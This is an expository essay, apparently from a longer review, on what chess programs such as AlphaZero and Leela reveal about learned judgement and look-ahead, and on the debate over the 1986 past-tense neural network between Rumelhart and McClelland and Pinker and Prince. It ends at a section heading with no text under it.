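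This comparison uses the machine as a measuring instrument, so the machine doesn't have to think like a human. Gobet also proposed varying Deep Blue's settings to find out which kinds of play experts would call intuitive. IBM took the machine apart straight after the match, so nobody could try this on Deep Blue itself.

### Did chess lead AI astray?

Ensmenger, a historian, takes the comparison between chess and the geneticist's fruit fly seriously and asks how the choice of chess affected AI. Minimax programs were easy to write, and one commercial version fitted into 1,024 bytes. They worked even when they contained mistakes, and they played better on faster computers. Chess also had ratings and tournaments, which measured each improvement and attracted publicity. When Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the 1960s, researchers arranged for him to play one called MacHack and advertised his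 defeat, although he had never claimed to be a good player. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned selective designs.

The result, in Ensmenger's view, was much better chess but little theory of computation or of the mind. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, made the same complaint in 1997. He wrote that if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

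The charge fits the tournament programs. The findings about chunks, templates and depth of search in people came from experiments on chess players and programs that simulated them, not from building faster engines. Chess served psychology well when researchers kept checking their programs against people, so the fault lay in what the tournaments rewarded. Ensmenger also exaggerates the contrast with human play when he writes that people rarely think more than one or two moves ahead. Masters in Gobet's experiment with Swiss players averaged five plies, or two and a half moves for each side.

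Another of Ensmenger's judgements no longer holds. He wrote in 2011 that computer chess had not had a second productive period, and that some researchers hoped the Asian board game Go would yield more theory. The best Go programs then played no better than advanced amateurs. Within a few years a learning program had mastered Go, and its makers then applied the method to chess.

### A network that learned from its own games

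*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that the company DeepMind gave the rules of chess but no human games or advice. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability *p* for each possible move, which indicates how promising the move is, and a value *v* between −1 and 1, which estimates the result of the game.

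A search then uses both outputs to explore one line of play after another from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good values, and have so far received few visits. When the search ends, the program chooses its move based on how many visits each received.

AlphaZero began with random weights and played both sides of every game. Training adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity, plus a small penalty for large weights:

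(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here *z* is the result of the game, π is the share of the search's visits that each move received, and the sum runs over the moves. If the network estimated a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win (*z* = 1), the first term is 0.64, and training pushes the estimate up. Suppose the network also gave two moves equal probability, but the search spent 80% of its visits on one and 20% on the other. The second term falls from 0.69 to 0.50 as training moves the network's probabilities to match those shares. The network learns to produce at once what the search took many steps to find, and the improved network then guides a better search.

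AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program of the same general type as Deep Blue, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues called this selective search arguably more "human-like" and traced the idea to Shannon.

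The comparison with human intuition is partly justified. In Gobet's account of human skill, players use familiar patterns to find moves and judge positions, and AlphaZero's network has one output for each task. But with a minute per move, the program still examined nearly five million positions, while grandmasters seldom examine more than 100 continuations. It also needed far more practice than any person gets. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) report in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that the version they tested trained on 44 million games. Someone who finished a game every hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

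### Human concepts in the network

AlphaZero made it possible to ask whether a learner with no human teachers would arrive at human ideas. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that networks trained on human data may contain human concepts simply because the data do, and that this explanation cannot apply to AlphaZero, which was not trained on human data.

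In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some concepts from Stockfish's scoring formula and wrote 116 more themselves. They then fed positions from human games to the network and recorded the activity of its units, 16,384 in each of 20 layers.

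The researchers trained a probe for each concept and layer, then tested it on new positions. A probe is a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the layer's activities. They scored most probes by r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For comparison, they also trained probes that used only the board as input, and others that predicted random numbers instead of concepts.

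Many chess concepts were easier to read from AlphaZero's trained network than from the board. Once the network had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, probes placed after ten layers predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. Early in training, AlphaZero judged positions mainly by material, and king safety and mobility became important later. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, especially those about pawns, never became readable.

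The researchers looked at the 12 positions in which the probe most overestimated White's score compared with Stockfish. White could capture Black's queen in all of them. Stockfish's formula can leave out a pending capture because the program's search will account for it. The probe's higher scores apparently reflected information about the threat in AlphaZero's network.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept. The board already contains all the information, so a probe can only show that the network has put some of it into an easily readable form. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the concept. One could test this by changing only the concept and seeing whether the network chooses a different move, but this is seldom possible in chess. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king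 in check. When a probe for "threats" scores poorly, the network may lack the concept, weigh threats differently from Stockfish, or store them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

### New concepts for four grandmasters

Probes find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that had no name. They compared lines of play the program chose with lines it rejected, and looked for patterns of activity that were consistently stronger or weaker along the chosen line.

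The candidate patterns then went through two filters. The first kept only patterns that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. The second kept only patterns that fitted the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games better than its activity on human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then solved puzzles that illustrated some of the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

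| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it there. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had at first solved none of the four puzzles on this concept, but later solved two of the four new ones.

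All four players improved, but the numbers are very small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles in each stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the gains amount to five, three, two and one puzzles. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could explain some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, although they used such a control for the student network. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

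Novelty is even harder to establish. The filter compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, which is an indirect guide to what grandmasters know. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn with a bishop is an old idea, but suggest that the sacrifice it prepared was new. Their study gives modest evidence that experts can learn from AlphaZero, and weaker evidence that what the experts learned was previously unknown.

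### Strong play without a search program

AlphaZero combines a network with a search, so its victories do not show how well the network would play alone. Ruoss and colleagues measured this by switching the search off. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, and a network they had trained to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after each legal move. Their training data contained 15.3 billion of these estimates, for positions from 10 million human games. Their network played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

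| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | |
| AlphaZero, position values only | 1992 | |
| AlphaZero, complete | | 2470 |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | |
| Leela, position values only | 2418 | |
| Leela, complete | | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | |
| Stockfish, as used to train that network | | 2711 |

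These ratings come from a tournament among programs and are not comparable with human ratings. Against people in fast online games, Ruoss and colleagues' network reached 2895, which is grandmaster level on the site where it played. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memory cannot explain the result. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also describes a newer Leela network as playing at grandmaster strength using only its move probabilities.

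Search still improves play a great deal. The full version of AlphaZero was rated 478 Elo points above the stronger half of its network playing without search, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 94%. The network trained on Stockfish's estimates also owes its skill to search, though indirectly, since Stockfish produced those estimates by searching for the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing time.

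A network without a search program might rely only on how the current position looks, or it might have learned to work out future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on Leela's network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In one, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

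Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They altered a puzzle slightly, ran the network on both versions, and copied one square's activity from the altered version into the original. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, that square's original activity had carried information needed to find that move.

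The square of White's *second* move, h4 in the example, was unusually influential. Interfering with it in a middle layer had, on average, the same effect as cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the equivalent drop was from 50% to about 37%. The researchers also found a connection that often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that connection to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe identified White's second move with 92% accuracy.

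This is better evidence than a probe alone can give, because the interventions changed the network's choice. But it comes from selected puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues do not suggest that the network looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found the effect as far ahead as the fifth ply and, weakly, the seventh, along with signs that the network evaluates alternative lines. The results varied greatly with the type of puzzle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that preferences acquired in training can override the look-ahead.

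### Chess as evidence of a kind of mind

Deep Blue searched an enormous number of positions and scored them with hand-made rules, while AlphaZero relied on learned judgement and a much smaller search. Both played better than any person, so we can't tell from a system's strength at chess what process produces it. The two designs have since merged in Stockfish 17, the strongest engine of 2025, which combines a classical search with a neural network that helps it score positions, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). When Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 recent groups of chess studies, they did not accept good moves alone as evidence of planning.

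The same caution applies to quick judgement in people. Holding and his opponents argued over whether masters win by recognition or by search, and they measured search by the moves players mentioned aloud. Leela's network outputs a move in a single pass without listing any lines of play, yet on some puzzles that output depends on a move two plies later. A grandmaster's first impression may or may not work similarly, but a player's failure to mention any calculation doesn't rule that out.

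## The past-tense network of 1986 and its critics

English speakers can usually form the past tense of a new verb at once, but few can explain how. Linguists had long attributed this ability to rules that speakers follow unconsciously. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland described a neural network that formed past tenses and made some of the same mistakes as children, though it was given no rules. Two years later, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince responded with a critique of more than a hundred pages. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on the debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had won, but thought the study of language had absorbed the network's core ideas.

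### Children's errors and invented words

Regular English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", which is pronounced "t" after a voiceless consonant, as in "walked", "d" after a vowel or a voiced consonant, as in "jogged", and as a separate syllable after "t" or "d", as in "patted". About 180 verbs are irregular, including many of the most common. A few follow no pattern, such as "go" and "went", but many belong to small families, such as "sing, sang" and "ring, rang".

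Children learn past-tense forms in roughly three stages. At first they use only a few, mostly of common irregular verbs, and usually get them right. Later, when they know many more verbs, they begin to say "comed" or "camed" where they used to say "came". Finally they recover the irregular forms while still adding "-ed" to new verbs. Their accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then rises, which psychologists call U-shaped learning. The stages overlap for years, and one child may use "came", "comed" and "camed" in the same conversation.

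"Comed" interested psychologists because children seldom hear anyone say it, so they can hardly be imitating. Jean Berko had found more direct evidence in 1958 with what became known as the wug test. She asked children for the plurals and past tenses of invented words such as "wug". A child who turns "gutch" into "gutches" must be generalising, whereas one who says "witches" could have memorised it. Berko concluded that children know a rule, though not consciously. However, they gave the regular past tense of her invented verbs only 51% of the time, and that of the real verb "melt" 73% of the time.

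Rumelhart and McClelland agreed that rules describe fairly well how people speak, but they rejected the further claim that the mind stores those rules in a hidden code and consults them. They borrowed a comparison with a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule even though the wax doesn't contain one. The shape results from balls of wax pressing against one another.

### From sounds to features

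The network's input is a set of units that are either on or off, and a set has no order. If each unit stood for one sound, "pit" and "tip" would have the same code. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore started from overlapping triples of sounds, a scheme that the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren had proposed in 1969. The word "came" has three sounds: k, a long a (written "ay" here) and m. With # for the edge of a word, its triples are

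#-k-ay, k-ay-m, ay-m-#.

The overlaps between the triples preserve the order of the sounds. But 35 sounds yield more than 40,000 possible triples, and connecting that many input units to as many output units would take about two billion weights. Whole-sound triples are also too specific, because anything the network learned about k-ay-m would not help it with g-ay-m.

The solution was to break each sound into four features. In this simplified scheme, k and m are both interrupted consonants, but k is an unvoiced stop made at the back of the mouth, while m is a voiced nasal made at the front. The long a is a long, low vowel made at the front. Each unit in the network stands for a combination of three features, one from each of three neighbouring sounds.

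To code k-ay-m, the scheme first pairs the features of the two outer sounds by type: interrupted with interrupted, stop with nasal, unvoiced with voiced, and back with front. It then combines each pair with each of the vowel's four features, which turns on 16 units. One of them stands for "interrupted, vowel, interrupted", which "pat" also turns on. Training on one word therefore affects the network's response to similar-sounding words. To strengthen this effect, Rumelhart and McClelland also turned on most of the units that differed from the correct ones in one outer feature.

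The finished network had 460 input units for a verb's basic form, or stem, and 460 output units for its past tense. Every input unit connected directly to every output unit, through 211,600 adjustable weights that all started at zero.

### How a network learns an exception

An output unit adds up the weights from all the active input units and comes on with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−(sum − threshold)/T)),

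where T controls how random the response is. If the unit's response is correct, nothing changes. If the unit stays off when it should be on, the training procedure adds 1 to the weight from every active input and subtracts 1 from the threshold. If it comes on when it should be off, the procedure makes the opposite changes.

Rumelhart and McClelland demonstrated the effect with a miniature network of eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular response keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The only exception among the 18 patterns is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

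Suppose that output unit 7 receives weights of 20 from input 1, 22 from input 4 and −50 from input 7. Its threshold is fixed at zero and T is 15. The exception 1-4-7 produces a sum of −8, so the unit has only a 37% probability of coming on. If it wrongly stays off, the three weights rise to 21, 23 and −49, which raises the sum to −5 and the probability to 42%.

This correction also raises the weight from input 7, which must stay strongly negative to keep output 7 off in regular patterns such as 2-5-7. When the network gets one of these patterns wrong, training pushes that weight back down but leaves the weights from inputs 1 and 4 unchanged. Over many rounds, those two weights can grow until together they outweigh the negative weight from input 7.

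The miniature network was first trained on only the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, and it got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. It was then trained on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it was regularising the exception, and after 40 it still got units 7 and 8 wrong on the exception more than half the time. After 500 rounds it was almost always right, so it had learned the exception, lost it and relearned it, much as children do with "came".

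### Training on English verbs

The full experiment used 506 verbs, of which 98 were irregular. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the ten most common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, mostly regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. They reasoned that a child learns a verb's past tense only after learning its present tense well, and so would begin with a few common verbs and then acquire many others. They tested the network on the remaining 86 verbs, which were rarer.

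The output was difficult to read as a word because the active units hardly ever matched one exactly. For the trained verbs, Rumelhart and McClelland supplied a short list of candidates, which for "give" were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". They scored each candidate by the active features it accounted for, and split the credit when several candidates accounted for the same feature. The scores during training therefore show which of a few plausible forms fitted best, not what the network would have produced without the list.

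For the 86 test verbs, the researchers used a slower procedure that assembled its own answers from sound triples. This took 28 hours of computing, and they estimated that using the procedure throughout training would have taken more than three years.

After the first ten rounds of training, the correct forms of the common irregular verbs clearly outscored the regularised ones. Once the 410 new verbs were added, forms such as "gived" and "gaved" together outscored "gave" until about the thirtieth round. The correct forms then moved back ahead, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

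The network's output also resembled children's speech in finer details. The linguists Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin had found that preschool children regularised verbs such as "blow" most often and verbs such as "feel" and "catch" least often, and the network showed a similar order. Like the children, it tended to leave verbs that end in "t" or "d" unchanged. As training went on, forms like "camed" became more common relative to forms like "comed", a trend that another researcher had reported in children. Rumelhart and McClelland had designed the network to reproduce the three stages, so these further matches are better evidence for it than the U-shape is.

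Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the child "need not figure out what the rules are", or even that there are any. In their account, the child also doesn't have to decide whether a verb is regular, or whether to remember its past tense or work it out, because one procedure handles every verb.

### Counting the mistakes

In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince praised the network for being more explicit than theories of children's language usually were, and admitted that no rule-based theory was yet precise enough for a direct comparison. But they wanted to know whether the network modeled children accurately, and they began with the 72 regular verbs among the 86 verbs it had never seen.

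| What the network produced | Number of verbs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 | |
| The correct form and another | 12 | "mailed" and "membled" for "mail" |
| Only wrong forms | 6 | "slept" for "slip" |
| No form strong enough to count | 6 | "jump" |

Pinker and Prince counted only the first row as correct, which is 67%. Rumelhart and McClelland stressed that the correct form appeared for 60 of the 66 verbs that drew any response, or 83% of all 72 verbs. The figures differ because the network often produced two answers for the same verb. Both are far below an adult's performance, and both cover only new regular verbs, not the 420 verbs used in training.

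The kinds of error matter more than the exact percentage. Besides "membled", the network produced "toureder" for "tour" and "squawked" for "squat", and it marked the past tense twice in "typted" and "stepted". Rumelhart and McClelland expected people to make the double-marking errors occasionally, but doubted that people would make the oddest errors. They suggested that connections among the output units might remove these odd errors, but had not had time to try this.

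They also pointed out that Berko's children had done no better with new verbs. Pinker and Prince replied that such tests are notorious for underestimating what children know, and that children grow into adults who can always produce the past tense of "soak". The second reply is stronger, because the network had already seen each of 336 regular verbs at least 190 times and had almost stopped making errors on them, so more of the same training would have corrected little.

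Children do sometimes say "ated". The network can produce it too, because the vowel change and the ending are both responses to the same input and can occur together. Pinker and Prince accepted that children make this error but rejected this explanation for it. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) notes that children rarely produce forms like "camed", and rarely treat a regular verb as irregular by saying "pang" for "pinged". The network, by contrast, readily gave new regular verbs an irregular vowel, as in "sept" for "sip".

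### Words with the same code

The coding scheme was supposed to give every word its own set of units. For the English verbs in the experiment it did, but Pinker and Prince found a counterexample in Oykangand, an Australian language. It distinguishes "algal", meaning "straight", from "algalgal", meaning "ramrod straight". In Kirov and Cotterell's restatement, both words have the triples

#al, alg, lga, gal, al#.

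The longer word only repeats some of them, and a repetition doesn't change a unit that is already on, so no amount of training could make the network treat these words differently.

The scheme also fails to capture how similar words sound. "Slit" and "silt" have no sound triple in common, although they contain the same four sounds. Speakers evidently find such words alike, since English speakers have often swapped neighbouring sounds over the centuries, turning "brid" into "bird" and "hross" into "horse". Coding by features helps a little, but "brid" is still no closer to "bird" than to "bald".

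Critics also objected to the network's inductive bias. It could learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave words unchanged. No human language forms words by reversing them, but many add an ending to an intact stem. The network had no bias toward keeping the stem, so it had to learn to reproduce the stem's features one by one.

### What a verb's sound leaves out

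Because the network received only sounds, it had to treat words that sound alike as the same word. Yet "ring" becomes "rang" in the past tense, while "wring" becomes "wrung". Speakers also give verbs made from nouns the regular ending, even when they sound exactly like irregular verbs. They say that a baseball batter "flied out" because this verb comes from the noun "fly", meaning a ball hit high in the air. Similarly, they say that a hockey player "high-sticked" an opponent.

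Pinker and Prince argued that meaning is the wrong cue to a verb's past tense, so adding units for meaning to the network would not help. "Come" and "stand" keep their irregular past tenses in all their senses, and "forget" becomes "forgot" although its meaning has little to do with getting. They held that speakers must know which word they are using and whether it is basically a verb or a noun.

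The regular past-tense ending raises a similar problem. Its three pronunciations also appear in adjectives made from nouns, such as "hooked", "horned" and "one-handed". The "s" of plurals and possessives varies in nearly the same way, as in "Pat's", "Fred's" and "George's". A linguist can explain these patterns by assuming a single basic form for each ending and a few general rules of English pronunciation that adjust it. If a separate network handled each ending, every network would have to learn the pattern separately.

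Rumelhart and McClelland presented using a single procedure for all verbs as an advantage. Pinker and Prince replied that this made verbs look uniform only by ignoring the rest of English. They added that linguists propose rules mainly to break a complicated pattern into simple parts that interact, and only secondarily to explain how people generalise to new words.

### Where the U-shape came from

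The network's U-shaped curve turned downwards as soon as training included the 410 new verbs. The share of regular verbs rose from 20% in the first ten rounds to 80% from the eleventh round on. Pinker and Prince argued that this change caused the errors, and that other changes in the mixture could produce a curve of almost any shape.

They looked for a similar change in records of real children. In the speech of four children, the share of verbs that were regular stayed near 50% throughout and did not rise before errors such as "comed" appeared. A sudden growth in vocabulary did not always precede these errors either. The parents of one child, Eve, used irregular verbs three times as often as regular ones while she was making these errors. By contrast, once the network's training included all 420 verbs, it presented "go" no more often than any rare regular verb.

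Plural nouns are an even clearer case. Nearly all English nouns are regular, including most of the common ones, so children never go through a stage in which irregular plurals dominate. Yet in the recorded samples, a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times, starting at two years and four months, before he first said "foots" at three years and nine months.

Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their training schedule exaggerated the change in the mix of verbs a child learns from, but the records suggest that no such change occurs. Their network shows that a sudden influx of regular verbs can produce U-shaped learning, though the evidence from children counts against this as the usual cause.

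Pinker and Prince offered two other explanations. The ability to form rules might start working only after the child has matured or has learned enough examples. Alternatively, the child may not yet have realised that "came" is the past tense of "come", and so would have no pairs of forms to learn from. They thought the second more likely, because until about the time children begin to regularise, they often use the present tense where the past is required. But this explanation does not favour rules over networks, because a network without pairs of forms to train on would also have nothing to generalise.

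Pinker and Prince made a similar point about the network's other successes. They sketched a simple rule-learner that compares "walk" with "walked" and "tip" with "tipped", finds that both add a "t" sound, and combines the two cases into one candidate rule for a wider class of verbs. A candidate grows stronger with every verb that fits it, and several candidates may compete to supply a past tense. Such a system would also regularise some irregular verbs before it learned their correct forms. If so, the resemblance between the network and children can't show that children do without rules. However, Pinker and Prince offered no simulation of their system to compare with the network's results.

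### A rule and a memory

Pinker and Prince preferred an account in which speakers form the past tense in two ways. They memorise irregular forms such as "went" one by one. For regular verbs they use a symbolic rule, "add -d to the stem", which can apply to any verb, whatever its sound. The rule applies unless a memorised form blocks it, so an adult who remembers "came" does not say "comed". Children say "comed" because they have acquired the rule, but "came" does not yet consistently block it.

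If this is right, irregular verbs should show the effects of human memory, and in several ways they do. Those that survive tend to be very common or to belong to families of similar words, such as "blow", "grow", "throw" and "know", and both properties make words easier to memorise. Which verbs belong to these families is unpredictable, since "flow" and "glow" are regular. People may also know an irregular verb well but find its past tense strange, as with "forwent" in place of "forgo" in "forgo the pleasure".

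Unlike rare irregular verbs, rare regular verbs sound no odder in the past tense than in the present. "Genuflected", for example, is as good a past tense as "walked". A rule that adds "-ed" whatever the verb would have this effect. Researchers later looked for further evidence of two routes, a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones, in patients with brain damage and in other languages.

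In *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)*, part of an exchange on an electronic mailing list in September 1988, Pinker and Prince conceded that networks like this one could help explain the irregular verbs, whose families depend on just the kind of similarity that such networks detect. They disputed the claim that regular verbs work in the same way.

### One network or all networks

Many of the objections apply only to the 1986 network. Another designer could choose a code that distinguishes "algal" from "algalgal", present verbs in more realistic proportions, or train on plurals as well as past tenses. Rumelhart and McClelland claimed only that their code was sufficient for about 500 common English verbs.

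A more general objection is that the network had no way to represent "any verb", only the sound features of the verbs it was trained on. It could therefore fail on "jump" if its sound features had weak or conflicting links to the regular ending. Marcus (2003) calls rules over such general categories algebraic and compares them to equations such as "progressive = stem + ing", in which "stem" is a variable that can stand for any verb.

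Pinker and Prince predicted that other networks would fail in the same way if they linked the sound features of the stem directly to those of the past tense. They cited one test, by Dana Egedi and Richard Sproat, whose network had an intermediate layer of units and learned by backpropagation. It also coded sounds by their position in the word and read out its answers differently. According to Pinker and Prince, its successes and failures were nearly identical to those of the 1986 network. This makes it less likely that the overlapping triples alone caused the failures, though two designs are a small sample.

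They did not claim that every network must fail. Someone could wire a network to behave exactly as the regular rule requires. But the design would then come from the rule, and the rule would still explain why people speak as they do. The network would show only how simple units might carry out the rule.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected to this argument in the same exchange. He called himself a sceptic about connectionism's achievements and an agnostic about its future, and he agreed that Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed too much. But he thought the failure of one network showed only that that network failed. He saw nothing in Pinker and Prince's description that made the past tense look hard for a statistical learner. Such a learner could sample many verbs, discover that one ending usually works, and learn the smaller patterns among the exceptions. If it also needed to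 know about plurals or pronunciation, it could learn those from examples too.

Harnad also thought it premature to test small models against the details of child development. A model of one isolated skill can be designed in so many ways that a good fit means little, and he advised researchers to extend such models to more human abilities before refining them. Pinker and Prince sharply disagreed. The details were informative in this case, since records of children's verbs exposed a false assumption in the training schedule that the network's overall accuracy would never have revealed.

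Harnad's best point concerned where a rule comes from. Pinker and Prince had already written that they did not think the past-tense rule was inborn, and had sketched a way for a child to learn it. But they suggested that children need some prior organisation, because people regularise verbs made from nouns after hearing almost no relevant examples. Harnad asked whether this meant that there was a part of the system children could not learn from what they hear. He also objected that Pinker and Prince had described a network that someone wires up to follow the rule, when the case at issue was a network that learns to follow it from examples. The difference matters because if a network learned the regular pattern from ordinary verbs, its builders would not have supplied the rule. Pinker and Prince's next message was brief and answered neither point.

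## Later networks and the past-tense question

To answer Harnad's point, connectionists needed a network that learned the regular past tense from examples and applied it to new verbs as reliably as adults do. Networks in the 1990s achieved parts of this, mostly by simplifying the problem. By 2018 a network could do it for thousands of English verbs, and the debate shifted to whether networks treat unfamiliar words as people do.

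### Repairs in the 1990s

Kirov and Cotterell list 13 successors to the 1986 network, published between 1991 and 2000. Many added an intermediate layer of units. Several replaced the overlapping triples of sounds with a template, a row of slots for the first sound, the second sound and so on. A template keeps the sounds in order but can't hold a word with more sounds than slots. Other networks only sorted words into classes, such as the types of German plural, and did not produce words. Networks that took a verb's meaning as input had to memorise how each word sounds, so they could not form the past tense of a verb that was not in their training data.

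Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman addressed the criticism that the 1986 training schedule had caused the U-shaped curve. They used an artificial vocabulary of words of equal length and kept the mix of verbs steady during training. The network switched back and forth between correct and regularised forms of individual irregular verbs, at different times for different verbs. Children waver in a similar way. Because the vocabulary was artificial, it remained unclear whether such a network could handle English.

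In 1995, Gert Westermann and Rainer Goebel built a network that read and produced words one sound at a time, so word length no longer mattered. They also gave it a separate memory for irregular verbs, which made it a network version of the two-route theory that Pinker and Prince favoured. It still failed to learn some very common German forms, including "gewesen" ("been"). Early sequential networks were hard to train, and better designs came into use only later.

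### Patients with selective impairments

If people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones, brain damage should sometimes harm one ability and spare the other. In 1997 two research groups reported patients with such selective impairments. One group, led by Michael Ullman and including Pinker, argued that the brain stores irregular forms in its memory for facts and applies rules using the system that handles learned procedures.

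Kirov and Cotterell note that other researchers doubted this interpretation. Linnaea Stockall and Alec Marantz, who recorded the brain's magnetic fields, argued in 2006 for a single route in which people break down both regular and irregular forms into a stem and a grammatical ending. Rumelhart and McClelland had proposed a different single route, a network without rules. Evidence against two routes is therefore not necessarily evidence for such a network.

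Selective impairments are also weaker evidence for two routes than they seem, because a single network may rely more on some units for irregular verbs and more on others for regular ones. Damage to one set of units would then impair performance on one kind of verb more than the other, even though the same procedure handles both.

### Four thousand English verbs

In 2018, Kirov and Cotterell tested an encoder-decoder network, a design that engineers had developed for machine translation. The encoder takes in a verb's sounds in order and represents each one, in its context, as a list of numbers. The decoder then produces the past tense one sound at a time. At each step, it uses the parts of the encoder's output most relevant to the next sound to assign a probability to every possible sound and to stopping. For "walk", it should produce the four sounds of "walked" and then stop. If each of these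 five choices had a probability of 0.9, the whole word would have a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The data were 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular. The network trained on a random 80%, with 10% held back for adjustments and 10% for the final test. Every verb counted equally, however common it was, and the mix of verbs stayed the same throughout. A second network also learned three other forms of each verb, such as "walking" and "walks", with a label indicating which form to produce.

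For comparison, Kirov and Cotterell ran a program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules. It compares verbs with their past tenses and merges similar changes into broader rules. It can learn from "want", "need" and "start" to add a syllable after "t" or "d", and from "read", "lead" and "breed" to change the vowel. Both rules apply to the invented verb "gleed". The program scores each rule by how reliably it works and how many verbs it covers, and the scores determine which past tense it favours.

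| Correct past tenses | Regular, in training | Irregular, in training | Regular, unseen | Irregular, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, past tense only | 99.9% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| Network, four verb forms | 100% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 28.6% |
| Rule learner | 99.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The network's low score on unseen irregular verbs is not a fault, because someone who had never heard the past tense of "throw" would probably also say "throwed". All of its errors on irregular verbs were regularizations like this one, with no blends such as "ated". Kirov and Cotterell list five unseen irregulars that the network got right. Three of them, "retold", "partook" and "withdrew", are prefixed forms of verbs in the training set. The other two were "slung", which resembles "flung" and "clung", and "forsook". The test used a random tenth of 168 irregular verbs, or about 17, so each verb changes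 the score by about six percentage points. The same network scored 53.3% on the irregular verbs held back for adjustments.

The rule learner's score of zero also calls for caution. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann, 2022) reports that the learner got 38% of unseen irregular verbs right when trained on a slightly larger set.

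Several objections from 1988 did not hold for this network. It reads sounds in order, so it can distinguish "algal" from "algalgal", and "slit" from "silt", which has the same sounds in a different order. It almost never fails on a new regular verb. One network can learn several endings, and it learned the past tense faster when it learned the other forms alongside it, presumably because the forms share patterns of pronunciation. It worked from sounds alone but did not fail as Pinker and Prince had predicted such networks would.

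Other objections remained. The network cannot give "write" and "right" different past tenses unless someone marks them as different words, though the rule learner has the same limitation. Nobody had established which unnatural patterns, such as reversing every word, the network would learn too easily. It also showed no general dip in accuracy on irregular verbs, although some verbs switched between correct and incorrect forms, as they had in Plunkett and Marchman's simulations. Over successive rounds of training, the network changed its past tense of "cling" from "clinged" to "clung" and back to "clinged".

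### Fifty-eight invented verbs

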